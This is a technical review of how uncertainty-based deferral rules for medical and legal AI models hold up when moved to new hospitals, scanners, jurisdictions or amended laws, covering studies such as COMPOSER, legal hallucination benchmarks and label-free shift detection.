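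Under the harder split, deferral raised accuracy on the remaining images from 68 to 85 percent, but it meant sending the most uncertain 75 percent to human reviewers. The gain came mainly from normal images. The model recognised only 61 percent of the abnormal images that were not deferred, and the published rates imply that about 18 percent of its remaining "normal" outputs were wrong.

Confident errors and needless reviews can also increase together. Average entropy, the uncertainty score, was 0.10 for correct outputs and 0.51 for wrong ones with the random split, but 0.29 and 0.41 with the resolution split. On average, the correct outputs were less certain and the wrong ones more certain, so a cut-off between the two random-split averages would tend to miss more errors and defer more correct outputs.

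A hospital using one network instead of the study's five would have lost little accuracy. Under the resolution split, accuracy averaged over all coverages was 78.6 percent with the ensemble's entropy and 77.9 percent with one network's highest class probability.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that declines cases

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) present COMPOSER, a model designed from the start to move between hospitals. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and basic patient information to estimate every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis. The team trained it on intensive care and emergency patients at the University of California San Diego, then tested it on about 376,000 stays at Emory University Hospital.

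To keep the model from relying on how often doctors order tests, its first layer shrinks each measurement towards the average as it ages. The weight is

2 · (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24))),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and the network learns α for each type of test. With α = 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a day-old one 0.54 and a two-day-old one 0.24. The age of a result therefore affects how much it counts, but the model doesn't receive the age as a separate clue.

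COMPOSER then compares the patient's record with two sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the record is more unusual than at least 95 percent of the examples in both sets, the model outputs "indeterminate" instead of a prediction. This check needs no separate calibration set. But the developers chose the examples partly for how well the model handled them, so the 95 percent threshold carries no statistical guarantee.

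The team set the alarm threshold at the level that caught 80 percent of sepsis hours in the San Diego training data and did not change it afterward.

| Setting | Hours with sepsis | Sepsis hours caught | Alarms that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, San Diego | 4.1% | 80.1% | 38.0% | 0.953 |
| Intensive care, Emory | 2.9% | 78.9% | 24.3% | 0.925 |
| Emergency, San Diego | 4.7% | 78.1% | 20.1% | 0.945 |
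| Emergency, Emory | 2.7% | 70.5% | 13.4% | 0.938 |

The share of alarms that were correct fell largely because sepsis is rarer at Emory. The odds correction predicts a fall from 38 to about 30 percent in intensive care, and from 20 to about 12 percent in the emergency department. Prevalence therefore accounts for more than half of the drop in intensive care and all of the drop in the emergency department. The share of sepsis hours caught in the emergency department also fell by 8 points, but that share doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so the patients or their records there must have differed.

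The move didn't leave staff with many more declined cases. In intensive care, the model declined 25 to 28 percent of hours without sepsis and 12 to 14 percent of hours with it, across both hospitals and a later period in San Diego. Only about 1 percent of patients with sepsis had all their sepsis hours declined. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 85 percent fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a plain neural network. But the plain network also lacked the layer that discounts old results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining cases. Shashikumar and colleagues don't say what a nurse or doctor should do with an "indeterminate" result.

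In 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reported that using the COMPOSER model in two San Diego emergency departments had been associated with a 17 percent relative reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis. This result is encouraging for the model as a whole, but both departments belong to the system that supplied its training data. In a newer version, when a patient's score falls in an uncertain range, the case goes to a language model that considers 19 conditions, including several that resemble sepsis.

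### Where deferral still helped

The table sets the error rate among the outputs a rule kept against the rate without deferral.

| Change | Share deferred | Error rate, all cases | Error rate, cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle signals, new people | 50% | 49% | 32% |
| Endoscopy, other resolutions | 75% | 32% | 15% |
| Retinal photographs, another collection | 20% | 40% | 38% |
| Muscle signals, another dataset, after retraining | 50% | 66% | 63% |

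The ranking remained useful after the first two changes but was almost useless after the other two. A model's overall performance at the new site doesn't reliably show whether its ranking is still useful. The endoscopy networks had an AUC of only 0.72 and still benefited from deferral, while the American network reached 0.94 on Indian patients but went wrong at high referral rates.

The type of change is more informative because it determines how much lost performance a hospital can recover. If the disease is only more common, or a camera shifts all the scores in one direction, the scores still rank patients in the same order, and new cut-offs or split referral can recover much of the loss. If the new images distort the features that the last layer relies on, as in Mardhani's test, that order is lost and changing the cut-offs cannot restore it.

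For a given type of change, deferral usually helps less as the shift grows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that the benefit of deferring the least confident 10 percent of predictions shrank to nothing under larger shifts. For the most overconfident models, deferral ended up lowering accuracy. Maganti found an exception when adding noise and blur to retinal photographs. Deferring uncertain pixels cut errors by 46 percent on clean images, 8 percent after a mild change and 25 percent after a strong one. The rule may therefore work poorly even when image quality changes only slightly.

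Most of these tests ranked the new site's cases against each other, which in effect defers a fixed share of them. Few carried a fixed cut-off over to the new site, as a hospital that buys a finished product would, and the results of those few vary widely. The lung cancer cut-offs kept errors low on slides from other institutions, COMPOSER declined about as many cases at Emory as in San Diego, and the thyroid rule sent five of every six images to a radiologist.

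## When the rule meets another jurisdiction or changed law

A new camera or an older group of patients changes the images or records that a model receives. A different jurisdiction or an amended law often causes concept shift instead, which means the correct answer changes even though the facts of the case stay the same word for word.

### Two limitation periods

A limitation period is the time within which someone has to sue. Suppose State A allows three years for injury claims and State B allows two. A model trained on State A's cases processes a claim from a customer who sued two years and seven months after slipping in a shop.

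| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation period | 3 years | 2 years |
| Model's output | in time | in time |
| Uncertainty score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Correct answer | in time | too late |

The text is the same in both states, so it gets the same score. With a cut-off of 0.05, the output is accepted without human review in both states, and in State B it is an escaped error.

Now suppose a firm in State B runs 1,000 such claims through the model, spread evenly over the four years after each accident. The model has learned State A's three-year limit, so it is uncertain only about claims filed within about five weeks of that limit, and the rule defers those 50. In State A, the other 950 outputs would all be right. In State B, the model wrongly labels the 250 claims filed between two and three years "in time". Reviewers receive only 25 of these, so 225 of the 950 outputs that are not deferred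 are wrong, a selective risk of 24 percent. Coverage is 95 percent in both states, so the firm can't detect the problem from the reviewers' workload. The rule also sends the lawyers claims filed about three years after the accident, although the close calls in State B are those filed at about two years.

The score could change if the input named the state. The correct answer to "is this claim in time in State B?" doesn't depend on who is asking, but the model was trained on few or no questions like it. The model may be unsure about such a question, which is safe, or confidently wrong. Most of the studies below bear on which happens.

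Legal change can also be visible. A new statute may bring new terms and forms, and another country's courts may write their judgments differently.

### Amended statutes

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a termination notice had to send the landlord a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. The same emailed objection is therefore invalid if sent in February 2024 but valid if sent in February 2025.

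*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 questions based on six German statutes. A language model wrote the questions and experts checked them. When the answer depended on an amendment made after a model's training data ended, the models did much worse if they had to answer from memory.

A newer model doesn't necessarily solve this, because the law that governs a case is often the law in force when the events happened. In one of the questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August allowed it. A model that applies the current text gets the case wrong. Web search made this mistake common because the models tended to use the newer version of the law. The most reliable remedy was to extract the date of the events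 from the question and give the model only the provisions in force on that date.

### Which country a chatbot assumes

People who ask a chatbot about their rights often leave out where they live. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that name no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". They gave each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models from American and Chinese developers, under three sets of instructions. They then recorded which country's institutions each of the 2,520 responses assumed.

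| Instruction | English prompt, US rules assumed | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules assumed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without added instructions, most responses to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. All seven models showed this tendency, whichever country they came from. When the models were told to give one answer, comparisons fell below 1 percent.

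A deferral rule needs one output per case, so a developer will usually include an instruction like this. The instruction removes the best sign that a response depends on a missing fact. An English speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may then get American rules, with nothing to show that the country was a guess. Wang and Suresh did not measure confidence, so it is unclear whether a confidence score would have flagged these guesses. Their prompts were also phrases, and real users may give more clues by asking full questions.

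As with the missing kidney test in the antibiotic example, the simplest protection is for an agency to add the place and date of the events to its checklist and defer any case that lacks them.

### American case law

Naming the jurisdiction helps only if the model can state that jurisdiction's law accurately. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave the first systematic evidence of how often public language models get the law wrong. They asked the models questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion or whether the court upheld the lower court's decision. On questions with a checkable answer, the error rate ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT 4 to 88 percent for Llama 2.

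The errors also varied by court. In an earlier version of the study, which tested three models, Dahl and colleagues found the fewest errors for the Supreme Court and the most for the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among the regional appeals courts, the models did best on those covering New York and California and tended to do worst on those in the middle of the country.

They also measured confidence by drawing ten samples and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points for PaLM 2, 11 for GPT-3.5 and 45 for Llama 2, and all three models were overconfident.

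These averages cover very different situations. When PaLM 2 was asked for the citation of a district court case, with three worked examples in the prompt, it was wrong 99.9 percent of the time. But its samples almost never agreed, so the gap was only 0.1 points, and a deferral rule would have sent nearly all these questions to a lawyer. When GPT-3.5 was asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled one of its earlier decisions, it was wrong 98 percent of the time with a gap of 68 points. Its average confidence was therefore about 70 percent, and the rule would have let many wrong answers through without review.

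In the second task, which is about changed law, the models also invented changes. When asked when the court had overruled cases it had never overruled, GPT-3.5 gave a year 82 percent of the time and PaLM 2 did every time. Llama 2 did so only 3 percent of the time, but it also often rejected true premises.

Newer models make fewer errors than these, though progress has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.2 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

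These rates can't be compared directly with those of Dahl and colleagues, because a model that drafts a document can cite whichever cases it recalls best. The count also misses real cases that don't support the argument, because it includes only citations that match no real case or carry another case's name. The later models cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5, and less famous ones, which makes checking harder. More recent models can still choose the wrong authority, as Demir found in the test of case holdings described earlier.

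### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared cities by posing the same legal problems in each. The researchers turned 100 posts from a legal advice forum into short scenarios about housing, work, family, crime and traffic, and removed any sign of where they came from. In one, a landlord hasn't returned a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, cite the provision that applied and summarise it. Two lawyers compared each summary with the real text.

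| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Major, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 13% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 40% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 38% |

A hallucination here is a summary that doesn't match the cited law. Minor hallucinations include a reference off by one subsection, so the column for major hallucinations is the better guide to harm. A firm that tested GPT-4o on Californian questions and then opened a London office would have had three times as many major hallucinations in London.

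Curran and colleagues suggest that models are less accurate on the law of smaller jurisdictions because people write less about it online. The Australian results fit this explanation. The models were wrong 39 percent of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and all 32 times they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. But size can't be the whole explanation, since England has more people than California. Californian law is also concentrated in a few large codes, which may be another factor. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London.

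The team ran every question ten times and counted how many responses were identical. Higher agreement was associated with fewer hallucinations. The rank correlation was −0.89 (−1 would be perfect), or −0.94 for major hallucinations. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a deferral rule would work. The correlation compares only the order of error rates across ten groups of answers, one for each level of agreement. It would be a perfect −1 even if the error rate fell steadily from 60 percent in the group with the least agreement to just 51 percent in the group with the most. The study also doesn't report agreement by city. A fixed cut-off would send more Sydney questions to a lawyer if the models' answers to them were less consistent, but if they were just as consistent, the extra errors would go unreviewed.

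### Saudi and European data protection law

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) in July 2026 on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which covers similar subjects but is newer and much less discussed online. There were 60 questions on each law, each asked in Arabic and English. Most asked which article governs a matter or whether a named article does. The rest were trick questions with no correct article. The models could always reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. Usage limits reduced the planned 720 responses to 372, spread evenly over the two laws and languages.

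| | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right article when asked directly | 94–100% | 7–40% |
| Fabricated a citation, all question types | 0–8% | 38–53% |
| Recognised a trap | 89% | 50% |

The ranges cover the three models. Of the 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference, so a compliance officer in Riyadh gains little by asking in English.

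Some of the traps tested whether the models could identify which rules were in force and where they came from. Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach is in the implementing regulations, not in the law itself. When asked which article of the law sets the deadline, the models made up a citation in six of nine responses. They also described the content of a repealed article in two of four responses.

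Stated confidence gave almost no protection against fabricated citations. It averaged 0.91 for them, compared with 0.95 for correct answers and 0.84 for all incorrect ones. A rule that deferred every answer below 0.8 would have caught only 8 of the 90 fabrications. A higher cut-off would catch more, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily, so Alrajeh concludes that any cut-off high enough to stop the fabrications would also reject most of the correct answers.

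Deferring every question about the Saudi law would have worked better than relying on the model's confidence. This much cruder rule would have sent about half of the responses to a reviewer and caught 91 percent of the fabrications. Alrajeh reports average confidences rather than a risk-coverage curve, so it is unclear how well confidence ranks the answers about each law.

Alrajeh recommends comparing every cited article with the official text before anyone relies on it. The check has to compare the article's subject as well as confirm that its number exists, because on Saudi questions that had an answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

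### Court decisions from other countries and periods

Researchers have also moved trained classifiers between legal systems. An early test, *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022), used the facts of appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to predict whether the court had approved them. It measured performance by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible outcomes so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

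A model trained only on translated cases from India's Supreme Court scored 50.5 on the Swiss cases, which Niklaus and colleagues counted as a clear failure. Adding the same Indian cases to the Swiss training data raised the score from 71.5 to 72.2. They attribute this small gain mostly to having more data, not to any similarity between the two legal systems. Models transferred better within Switzerland. The team divided the Swiss cases, which all end up before the same court, into eight groups by origin. For most groups, a model trained on another group did slightly better than one trained on the group itself.

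In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) tested changes over time with 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions. He divided them into the years before the war, the years after Russia annexed Crimea, and the years since the full-scale invasion. The task was to predict whether the court had granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The table gives macro-F1 for a language model with 278 million parameters.

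| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| Switzerland, then Ukraine 2008–2013 | 71.4 | 65.0 | 50.1 |
| Ukraine 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

Training first on Swiss cases raised the score in every period, by 3 to 10 points, but the score still fell by about the same amount from the first period to the last (21.3 points, compared with 20.3 without the Swiss cases). The scores of models already trained on a large collection of legal texts fell less, mainly because they started lower. A larger general model's score fell more, by 27.2 points.

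Outdated training explains only part of the decline. Even the model trained on decisions since 2022 scored only 60.3 on that period, so the recent cases seem to be harder. Of the 20.3 points that the pre-war model lost, about 7 reflect this difficulty and 13 reflect the model's age. Concept shift doesn't explain the whole decline either, because the mix of cases also changed, for example when Ukraine lost courts in occupied areas.

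The model trained on the newest decisions did well on the oldest. Ovcharov attributes this to new law mostly adding to old law, so that recent decisions still contain the earlier rules. That explanation can't hold when an amendment replaces a rule, as in the German examples, where newer models misjudged older facts. The Ukrainian test averages over thousands of disputes, so a single reversed rule would hardly affect the result.

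Training one model on the three periods in chronological order raised its score on the latest period by 16.5 to 19 points, and the general models scored no worse on the earliest period. Training in reverse order erased much of what they had learned about recent cases.

### From Australian to American law

A reward model scores candidate answers, and developers use the scores to train other models or to choose among answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to give higher scores to answers that a supplied legal text supports, and to abstentions when the text doesn't contain the answer. The legal examples came from a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They then tested the models on American law by measuring how often the right answer scored higher than a wrong one, which would happen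 half the time by chance.

| Model | Housing statutes: before | Housing statutes: after | Bar exam: before | Bar exam: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% | 70.4% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 60.7% | 61.5% |

Only Ministral's gain on housing statutes is clearly larger than chance variation. Before the extra training, Ministral preferred "yes" on nearly every housing question, so it was right on all the questions where "yes" was correct and on 0.3 percent of the others. Afterwards it was right on 61 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second. Part of the gain may therefore come from no longer favoring "yes". The training also included general examples from outside law. Those examples alone had improved Ministral's results on Victorian law by 8 points, so training on Australian law may have contributed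 little to the transfer.

Franzone and colleagues suggest that skill at checking an answer against a supplied text transfers between jurisdictions more easily than legal reasoning does. This fits the German study, where supplying the right version of the statute worked best. The American tests compared right answers with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the preference for abstaining also transferred.

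### Errors, confidence and deferral

None of these studies took a cut-off chosen in one jurisdiction or period and counted the errors that escaped in another.

| Study | What differed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues | date of the law | errors only |
| Niklaus and colleagues | country | errors only |
| Ovcharov | period | errors only |
| Liu and colleagues | version of the model | errors only |
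| Wang and Suresh | language of the prompt | country assumed |
| Dahl and colleagues | court, region and year | errors and calibration |
| Curran and colleagues | city | errors and agreement among samples |
| Alrajeh | law and language | errors, abstention and stated confidence |
| Franzone and colleagues | country | preference for right answers |

The studies that measured deferral in law stayed within one legal system. Saka set and tested cut-offs on random halves of the same set of human-rights cases. Santosh and colleagues came closer to testing changed law. They trained on the oldest cases from the same human-rights court and tested on the newest, and their scores still ranked errors fairly well. But they did not compare these results with results on cases from the training years, so it is unknown how much the passage of time affected performance.

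*Beyond Case Law* (2026) measured abstention on questions about statutes. When models had to answer from memory, those that abstained more often made fewer errors. HyperClovaX-14B abstained only 43 percent of the time when it should have because it had received only part of the relevant law. A firm that supplies a model with its home statutes and then takes on a foreign client may also leave the model with only part of the relevant law.

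Existing test datasets make deferral hard to study. Demir notes that almost all legal datasets include the correct answer among the options and count every error equally. Such tests don't penalize guessing, and their results don't show whether a model would defer to a lawyer when it should.

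## Detecting a shift and repairing the rule

A hospital or agency can look for a shift before anyone relies on the model. It runs the model on incoming cases, stores the outputs and hides them from staff, who decide every case as before. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation. Others call it a silent trial or shadow mode.

### The silent run

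Suppose a hospital takes over the eye model from the clinic that reviewed 200 of every 1,000 images. For a month, the software records each image's output, uncertainty score and camera, and whether the rule would have deferred the output. The hospital compares these images and scores with a reference set from the original clinic. It then labels a random sample, adjusts the cut-offs and tests the adjusted rule on images from the following weeks. If the rule passes, the hospital lets the outputs that the rule doesn't defer stand without review, but keeps checking a sample of them for as long as it uses the model.

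Labels are easier to get during a silent run than later, because a person decides every case anyway. A benefits agency can treat its officers' decisions as the correct answers. Some of those decisions will be wrong, so a second officer might recheck the files on which the first officer and the model disagree. The second officer should also recheck some of the files on which they agree, because checking only the disagreements leaves every shared mistake in place and makes the model look better than it is. For diagnoses on which experts often differ, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts or a further laboratory test.

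*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service. The team hid the AI's outputs from radiologists, reviewed them afterwards and used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* adds that a site should decide in advance who handles unusable scans and uncertain outputs.

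A silent run can't show whether the rule saves reviewers time or changes their decisions, because reviewers don't see the outputs. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found no clear guidelines for running them and wide variation in methods and measures.

### Checks that need no labels

Comparing the new cases with the old ones requires no labels from the new site, but each such comparison depends on an assumption about what a harmful shift looks like.

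| Check | Assumption | Shift that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases deferred | harmful shifts move scores across the cut-off | one that causes confident errors |
| Distribution of outputs | harmful shifts change the mix of outputs | a new scanner or population that leaves the mix alone |
| Features of the inputs | harmful shifts make the inputs look different | a changed law or coding rule |
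| Test for unfamiliar cases | errors fall mostly on cases unlike the training data | errors on familiar-looking cases |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | confidence relates to accuracy as it did at the old site | overconfidence at the new site |

The share of deferred cases is the easiest signal to watch. If the true share is still 20 percent, a sample of 1,000 cases will usually include between 175 and 225 deferrals. Of the two invented hospitals described earlier, the one with uniformly high uncertainty has 850, far outside this range, but the one with confident errors has 180, which is within it.

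Comparing all the outputs uses more information. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of outputs below each score at the two sites, and its statistic is the largest gap. Suppose the model gives 30 percent of the old images a disease probability below 0.05, but only 18 percent of the new ones. If no other score shows a larger gap, the statistic is 12 percentage points. With 2,000 old and 500 new images, a statistic above about 7 points would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

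*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also compared the images themselves, because many changes barely affect the outputs. A separate network turned each image into a list of features, and the test measured whether the features of old and new images differed more than those of two random groups would. The paper tried this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

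When the mammography scanner changed, the output test detected 25 percent of shifts with 250 new examinations, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80 percent. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, the output test detected less than 5 percent of shifts, about the same as its false alarm rate. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence, of which the feature tests detected less than half on average. With 1,000 images, the two kinds of test together detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80 percent of the time.

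Feature networks trained on unlabelled images worked best, even when those images were everyday photographs. The diagnostic model's own features did worse, probably because training had removed information that didn't help the diagnosis.

With enough cases, these tests also flag differences that have no effect on accuracy. Flagging individual unfamiliar cases has the same weakness. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) points out that refusing every unfamiliar question is too cautious, because models answer many of them correctly.

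The last check in the table, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The developer uses labelled cases from the old site to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy there. If the model was right on 90 percent of those cases, and 90 percent had a confidence above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If only 82 percent of cases at the new site exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy there is 82 percent. In tests on photographs and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

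In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) refine the method with MOVAL, a free tool that fits a separate threshold for each answer the model can predict. They tested it on 197 shifts in three image tasks, including skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions. For the best variant, separate thresholds cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of each class that the model recognises, were still off by about 15 points on average.

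MOVAL's error of 2.9 points is about as large as a rise in selective risk from 2 to 5 percent, so a hospital can't rely on it to detect such a rise. Its estimates are also inaccurate when the mix of answers changes sharply. They were off by 22 points on a test set with only the two rarest of ten classes. MOVAL is still useful for detecting large failures at sites without their own labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

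No improvement to these checks can make them catch every shift. Suppose the law at a new site is either the same as where the model was built or has been amended. If claimants file exactly the same claims in both cases, the model gives the same outputs and uncertainty scores.

Let D stand for everything a label-free check can use: the labelled cases from the old site, the inputs from the new one, and the model's outputs and scores. D has the same probability distribution in both worlds. A check is a rule that turns D, perhaps with the help of random numbers, into "alarm" or "no alarm". Therefore

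P(alarm | changed world) = P(alarm | unchanged world).

A check that raises a false alarm at 5 percent of unchanged sites therefore detects the amendment at only 5 percent of changed sites. This is true of any calculation on D, and more unlabelled claims don't help. Some amendments also alter the claims, for instance by introducing a new form, and a check may catch those, but no check can catch every amendment.

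Accuracy estimates have the same problem. In the limitation-period example, none of the released outputs were wrong in State A and 24 percent were wrong in State B. Any estimate made without labels must be the same for both states, so it is off by at least 12 percentage points in one of them.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without labels, a site can identify a model's accuracy only if its assumptions about the shift, together with the old data and the new inputs, determine how likely each answer is for each input. Even two ordinary kinds of shift can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a simple model outputs "diseased" whenever it finds spots on the retina, and 24 percent of patients have spots at the old clinic but 45 percent do at a new hospital. The disease may be more common at the new hospital (prevalence shift). Or more patients may have spots for another reason, such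 as age, while patients with and without spots are each as likely to have the disease as before (covariate shift).

| Per 1,000 patients | Old clinic | New hospital, prevalence shift | New hospital, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "diseased" | 240 | 450 | 450 |
| Actually diseased | 200 | 500 | 329 |
| Output "healthy" | 760 | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong "healthy" outputs | 40 | 100 | 29 |
| Error rate of "healthy" outputs | 5% | 18% | 5% |

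The hospital sees 450 "diseased" outputs under either explanation. If it accepts "healthy" outputs without human review, it misses 100 diseased patients under one explanation and 29 under the other.

Labels from the new site show whether the rule still works there. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many labels a site needs to reset conformal cut-offs separately for each answer. Suppose a clinic wants 95 percent confidence that its prediction sets contain the correct answer for at least 90 percent of healthy eyes and 90 percent of diseased ones. By their formula, it needs at least 42 labelled eyes of each kind. If 3 percent of patients have glaucoma, the clinic would have to label about 1,400 random images to get 42 diseased eyes. With fewer than 42, the method has to include "diseased"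 in every set, so the rule can never release a "healthy" output. Halving the error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

### Tracking amendments and jurisdictions

Legal amendments are easier to obtain than labels because legislatures publish them, and each amendment gives the new answer for every case it covers. An agency can therefore keep a register of the provisions its model depends on, listing each provision's jurisdiction and the dates each version was in force. The software uses the place and date on the checklist described earlier to look up the version that applies. If nobody has tested the model on that version, the case goes to a lawyer whatever its uncertainty score.

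A lawyer can often identify which cases a change in the law affects. If a legislature cuts a limitation period from three years to two, the answer changes only for claims filed between two and three years after the accident, so the firm can defer those and treat the others as before. Someone also needs to read new judgments for the register, because a court can change how a provision applies without altering its text. Hospitals can keep a similar list of diagnostic criteria and coding rules.

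### Repairing a change in prevalence

If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, a hospital can estimate the new prevalence without labels. At the old clinic, the spot-finding model flagged 80 percent of diseased eyes and 10 percent of healthy ones. If those rates still apply and π is the new prevalence, the share of patients flagged is 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π). A flagged share of 0.45 therefore gives a prevalence of 50 percent. The hospital then applies the odds correction described earlier. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends recalibrating models after such a shift and notes that this requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled cases.

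The prevalence has risen from 20 to 50 percent, which multiplies the odds of disease by four. The estimated risk for a patient without spots rises from 5 to 18 percent, so a clinic with a 10 percent cut-off will now review all 550 of these patients. The reviews are justified if the disease has become more common, but if the shift was in the inputs, the true risk is still 5 percent and they are unnecessary.

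Roschewitz and colleagues therefore try to identify the type of shift before anyone repairs the rule. Their 2024 method estimates the new prevalence from the model's probabilities, then resamples the old images to match it. If the features of the old and new images no longer differ, the shift was in prevalence. If they still differ, the inputs have changed, and comparing the model's outputs shows whether prevalence changed too. With 500 new images, the method identified 85 percent of prevalence shifts and 89 percent of scanner changes. With 1,000, it identified 85 percent of shifts that combined the two.

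This works because real images show much more than whether spots are present. A new scanner usually changes features that a rise in disease would not. But the method has no category for concept shift, so it would output "no shift" if a hospital changed its definition of disease.

### Repairing a change of scanner

In the earlier example of a redder camera, the hospital could correct the scores only if it knew how much the camera had changed them. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) estimates this change by comparing the ranks of scores from the old and new scanners. Suppose an image from the new scanner has a disease probability of 0.60, which is higher than 80 percent of that scanner's scores. If the score with that rank on the old scanner was 0.35, the software replaces 0.60 with 0.35,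 so the old cut-offs apply again.

They tested this on breast cancer screening, using mammograms from three makes of scanner absent from the model's training data. They measured performance by Youden's index, which combines the shares of cancers caught and healthy images cleared. On the scanner where the model did worst, the correction raised the index from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Unlabelled images from about 250 patients on the new scanner were enough to make the correction.

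Alignment assumes that cancer is about as common among the new scanner's patients as among the old one's, and that the model ranks patients as accurately as it did before. If cancer becomes twice as common, alignment lowers the scores until the same share of patients as before is above the cut-off, which hides the increase. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can avoid this by resampling the old scores to match it.

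Alignment also makes the share of deferred cases useless as a check, because it keeps the distribution of scores the same even if the images change. The hospital should keep the original scores and monitor them. Alignment restores any miscalibration the model had before the shift. In the mammography study, the expected calibration error was 13 percentage points on the old scanner, 29 on the new one and 14 after alignment, so the aligned scores would still be a poor basis for the cost rule.

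### Training a selector for other sites

Before deploying a rule at a new site, developers can also prepare it for shifts by training a selector, a small second model that decides which outputs to release. Fisch and colleagues did this for the lung cancer task described at the start of this report. Their selector uses the main model's confidence and several measures of how unusual a scan is. They trained it on 6,282 scans from 33 hospitals, repeatedly changing how much each hospital contributed to imitate moves to other sites. They then tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital.

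Across this task and two sets of everyday photographs, the selector reduced calibration error among the released cases by 18 to 25 percent compared with simpler methods such as ranking by confidence. In the hospital test, ranking by confidence also deferred a disproportionate share of the patients who later developed cancer, and the selector did so less.

The selector picks cases whose probabilities are reliable, but the outputs in those cases are not always right. For example, it may release a patient's case without human review because the estimated 30 percent risk of cancer is well-founded. That works when a doctor reads the probability, but not when a rule automatically accepts the output "no cancer". The method also depends on how well the simulated shifts match the real one, and 33 hospitals in one screening trial offer limited variety.

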